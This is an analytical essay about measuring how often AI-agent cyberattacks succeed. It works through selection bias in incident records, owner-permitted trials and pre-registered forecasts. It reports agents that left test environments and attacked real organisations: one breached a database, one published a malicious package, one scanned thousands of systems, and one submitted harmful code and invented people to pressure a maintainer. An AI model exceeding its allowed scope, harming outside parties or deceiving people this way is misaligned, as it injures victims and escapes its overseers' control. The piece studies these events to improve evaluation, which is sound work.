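The count of successes may also be too high, since agents sometimes report successes they haven't had. SharkNinja, the farm equipment maker Deere and two smaller businesses acknowledged an incident, and the engine maker Cummins was investigating. The other victims didn't reply. NorForge could also observe only people who had left their panels open. Fagerland saw no obvious espionage by states, and assumes such groups know how to secure a panel.

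### Agents that left their tests

When an analyst compares a test score with a criminal attack, the attacker, model, budget and target usually all differ. In 2026, several agents under test reached real systems with the same model and tools that evaluators had given them for a simulated attack. These incidents come close to the experiment an analyst needs, which no ethics committee would approve. In a selection diagram, most of the selection nodes disappear, and the main one left is the target.

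The best-known case is from July, when experimental OpenAI agents escaped their testing environment and got into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI development platform, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that it found three incidents in six runs, which had compromised three organisations:

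- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with a fictional one in the exercise, and got into a database.
- In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems.
- In another, an internal research model couldn't reach its intended target, scanned about 9,000 systems on the internet and broke into one company's application.

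UK AISI had a similar incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two cyber ranges. Evaluators had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. In the most serious actions, one agent submitted harmful code to a public open-source project and then invented people who pressed the project's maintainer to accept it, which the maintainer refused to do.

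Anthropic's cases show that a model can carry an attack from an exercise to a real company. AISI's cases show a defence that ranges generally lack, a person who finds a request suspicious. AISI found no resulting harm and reports that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

These counts don't give the share of attacks that succeed. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 are about one in 23,500, but most of those runs presumably never attacked a real system. AISI's 10 in 122, about 8%, is the share of runs in which an agent overstepped its task, whether or not it achieved anything. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, points out that neither OpenAI's record nor Anthropic's establishes how often such breaches recur.

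To estimate the success rate against real targets, an analyst would have to divide the number of successes by the number of runs that attacked one. AISI's report comes closest to allowing this because it includes failures. But its 10 runs weren't independent, since one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the actions came from a single line of activity. Even ten independent attempts to cause harm, all unsuccessful, would give a 95% interval for the success rate of zero to about 28%.

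The targets weren't a random sample either. One company had an unlucky name. The research model that scanned 9,000 systems could pick whichever was weakest. Suppose that only one system in a thousand has a flaw that the model can exploit. The chance that 9,000 systems include at least one is

1 − 0.999^9000 = 0.9999

A break-in was then almost certain, even though 99.9% of the systems were safe from the model. The analyst can conclude that some real systems are weak enough for the model to break into, but not what share of companies are that weak.

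The conditions also differed from those of real crime in other ways. Safeguards were off in AISI's runs, nobody was trying to make money, and no skilled operator helped. AISI had sometimes misconfigured the task so that it wrongly appeared solvable only by going beyond its intended scope. In the cases that involved Irregular's tests, the models generally treated the real computers as part of the exercise. This makes those cases easier to compare with tests, but they are poor evidence about whether a model would knowingly help a criminal. More worryingly, Anthropic's later review of the AISI case found that Mythos 5 was very difficult to divert from the attack even after the company told it that it was dealing with real developers, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

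### Trials with the owner's permission

Organisations can let evaluators attack or inspect their systems, which provides real targets without waiting for an incident. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran weekly sessions in which teams from nine UK government organisations used AI to search their published code for flaws. In a month they made 407 findings, some of them critical, and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. Some findings were already known and covered by other protections.

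This measures something different from an attack, because the teams looked for flaws and experts checked what the models reported, but nobody had to exploit a chain of flaws while defenders watched. The number of findings also depends on how much code the teams searched. With good software around them, many of the leading models were about equally good at scanning code, so a large difference between two models on a cyber range may mean little for how well they do this task.

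In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI ran a test closer to an attack, using a copy of its own research platform. Agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One model found a five-step route for less than £150 in tokens, and AISI's engineers thought routine review would probably have missed it. The copy had no real data or users, but it had the same defences as the working platform. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, while a more advanced one flagged some of it as abnormal.

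The trial fills two gaps that Zero Energy left, because its target was a cloud system that people had built for their own use and that had working detection. It also shows that "monitored" is too coarse a category, since two monitoring systems on the same network gave different results. But the trial covered only one organisation, and the account doesn't give the share of runs that succeeded. AISI's staff also knew the system, and a security researcher directed the model in one of the three methods. AISI plans to repeat the exercise as models improve, and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre plans a second phase that includes unpublished code. The results would be much more useful for checking estimates if both organisations used a fixed procedure each time and published the failures.

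### How attacks enter the record

Larger numbers of incidents wouldn't remove the main statistical problem, which is that the chance of learning about an attempt depends on how it ended. Write p for the true success rate, a for the chance that a successful attempt enters the record and b for the chance that a failed one does. The share of recorded attempts that succeeded is

p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

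If 5% of attempts succeed, and half of the successes but only 1% of the failures are recorded, then about 72% of recorded attempts are successes. With a thousand times as many incidents, the figure would be more precise but still about 72%.

In terms of odds, the formula becomes

recorded odds = true odds × (a ÷ b)

An analyst who knew the ratio a ÷ b could correct for the bias. If she knows only that the ratio is between 1 and 50, and the recorded success rate is 72%, the true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 72%.

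Failed hacking attempts leave little trace. According to the Associated Press, AI agents tried to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June 2026, and apparently failed. The research group Transluce didn't report the attempts to the Canadian government until 28 September, and couldn't confidently say whose agents they were.

Incident records can also understate the success rate. A victim of extortion always learns of the attack, but successful espionage may go unnoticed, while clumsy attempts set off alarms. If only 10% of successes and 40% of failures are recorded, a true success rate of 5% appears as 1.3%. Incident data on extortion and espionage therefore need different corrections.

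The way attacks are recorded also distorts comparisons between attacks with and without AI. Google's analysts find that the current AI frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", which makes them easier to catch. Suppose that AI makes no difference to success, so 10% of attacks succeed with or without it, and that half of all successes are recorded. Suppose also that defenders notice and record 5% of failed attacks led by AI but only 1% of other failed attacks. Then 53% of recorded attacks with AI succeeded, compared with 85% of those without it. AI appears to hinder attackers because success and the use of AI both affect whether an attack is recorded. By the rule about meeting arrows, looking only at recorded attacks opens a path between the two.

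Organisations also choose what to publish. The security company Manifold examined 59 public reports of agents that took harmful actions their operators hadn't intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives the median delay between the first action and disclosure as 70 days. Only 12% of the reports identified the exact model and version, and 24% fully explained the cause. After Anthropic's agents escaped from Irregular's test networks, Irregular published an account of what went wrong but didn't give a total number of incidents. Lawsuits may make companies more reluctant to disclose incidents. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI rejects the allegations.

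Even a large set of real cases can be unrepresentative. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports on 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. About 67% had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 6.5% had used it to move deeper into a network. The set includes only accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail, and users who do more probably leave more detail. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting the dangerous ones. The set also excludes people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

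Public databases have similar gaps. According to @IT's Japanese article *安全なAIモデルを使っても安心できない 攻撃者が狙う「AIの外側」*, the OECD's monitor of AI incidents collects only cases reported in the press and classifies some of them automatically. The article recommends using the monitor to look for trends, not as complete statistics.

### What a usable incident record would contain

An analyst needs enough detail about each attempt to place it in the causal diagram, and enough about how the record was made to estimate what is missing.

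| Entry | Use |
|---|---|
| Every known attempt, including failed and abandoned ones | Calculating a success rate |
| The target's size, layout and defences at the time | Comparing the target with test networks |
| Model, version, safeguards and scaffolding | Matching the attack with a score |
| Tokens, money and hours spent | Comparing budgets |
| Starting position and furthest stage reached | Separating entry from takeover |
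| What people did, and when | Separating autonomous attacks from assisted ones |
| Who noticed the attempt, how and when | Estimating the bias in the record |
| The evidence that attackers used AI | Leaving out speculation |

Researchers have occasionally obtained much of this for a single attacker. According to SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*, the research group OALABS received an intruder's entire working folder. It contained over 1,000 sessions with two AI coding tools, including the prompts, the models' reasoning and ten times when they flagged violations or balked. The man had almost no hacking skill and broke into at least 14 companies, but there is no evidence that he made any money. An analyst could use such logs to see where he got stuck and what his "successes" achieved. But this folder, the Cairn panels and the exploit_agent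 server all came to light through their owners' mistakes, so cautious attackers are missing from this evidence.

A better sample would start with a fixed group of companies that could be targeted. They could agree in advance to report every attempt they detect, whatever its outcome, and to let investigators search periodically for intrusions they missed. AI developers could add the number of accounts that attempted each stage of an attack. This record would still omit some attempts, but researchers could estimate how many by checking which attacks appear in only one of the two sources.

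### Registering a prediction beforehand

Once the outcome is known, an analyst can make almost any transport model fit. If 6.4% of attempts succeed, she can explain it by an entry rate of 20% and a takeover rate of 32%, or by 10% and 64%. To test a transport model, she has to fix these things before the trial: the AI model version, the scaffolding, the token budget, how targets are chosen, the starting position, the deadline and the definition of success.

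Suppose 40 companies, drawn at random from those that consent, each allow one attack from inside their network. In the earlier example, the analyst allowed for monitoring and turned a score of 0.6 into an estimated success rate of 0.32. She would predict about 13 successes, while someone who used the score unchanged would predict 24. If 13 attacks succeed, that result is about 470 times as likely at a rate of 0.32 as at 0.6. But it is only about four times as likely at 0.32 as at 0.21, the average that came from judging the gap in log-odds. A trial of this size can distinguish estimates that differ widely, but distinguishing close ones would take many more companies.

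Forecasters should register a probability for every possible number of successes, so that a vague forecast doesn't score well just by including every outcome. With a rate of 0.32, the analyst gives exactly 13 successes a probability of 13%. Someone who considers every number from 0 to 40 equally likely gives it 2.4%, and someone who uses a rate of 0.6 gives it 0.03%. Scoring each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result rewards forecasters for being both precise and right.

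The total number of successes can match the forecast even when the model is wrong, because errors can cancel. The analyst's model predicts success at 60% of unmonitored companies and 20% of monitored ones. Suppose the sample has 12 unmonitored and 28 monitored companies, and attacks succeed at 3 of the unmonitored companies and 10 of the monitored ones. The total of 13 matches her prediction, but if the true rate at unmonitored companies were 60%, three or fewer successes there would occur only about 1.5% of the time. Her claim that success rates carry over within each type of company has failed, and a forecast for a population with a different mix of companies would probably be wrong.

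She should therefore register the success rate for each type of company separately from the expected share of each type. If more companies have installed monitoring by the time of the trial, she can update the shares in the formula without changing the success rates that the trial is meant to test. Companies that consent may be better defended than others. The same reweighting can correct for this only if the sample includes both better and worse defended companies and the record describes their defences. The evaluators also have to agree beforehand to publish the result even if every attack fails.
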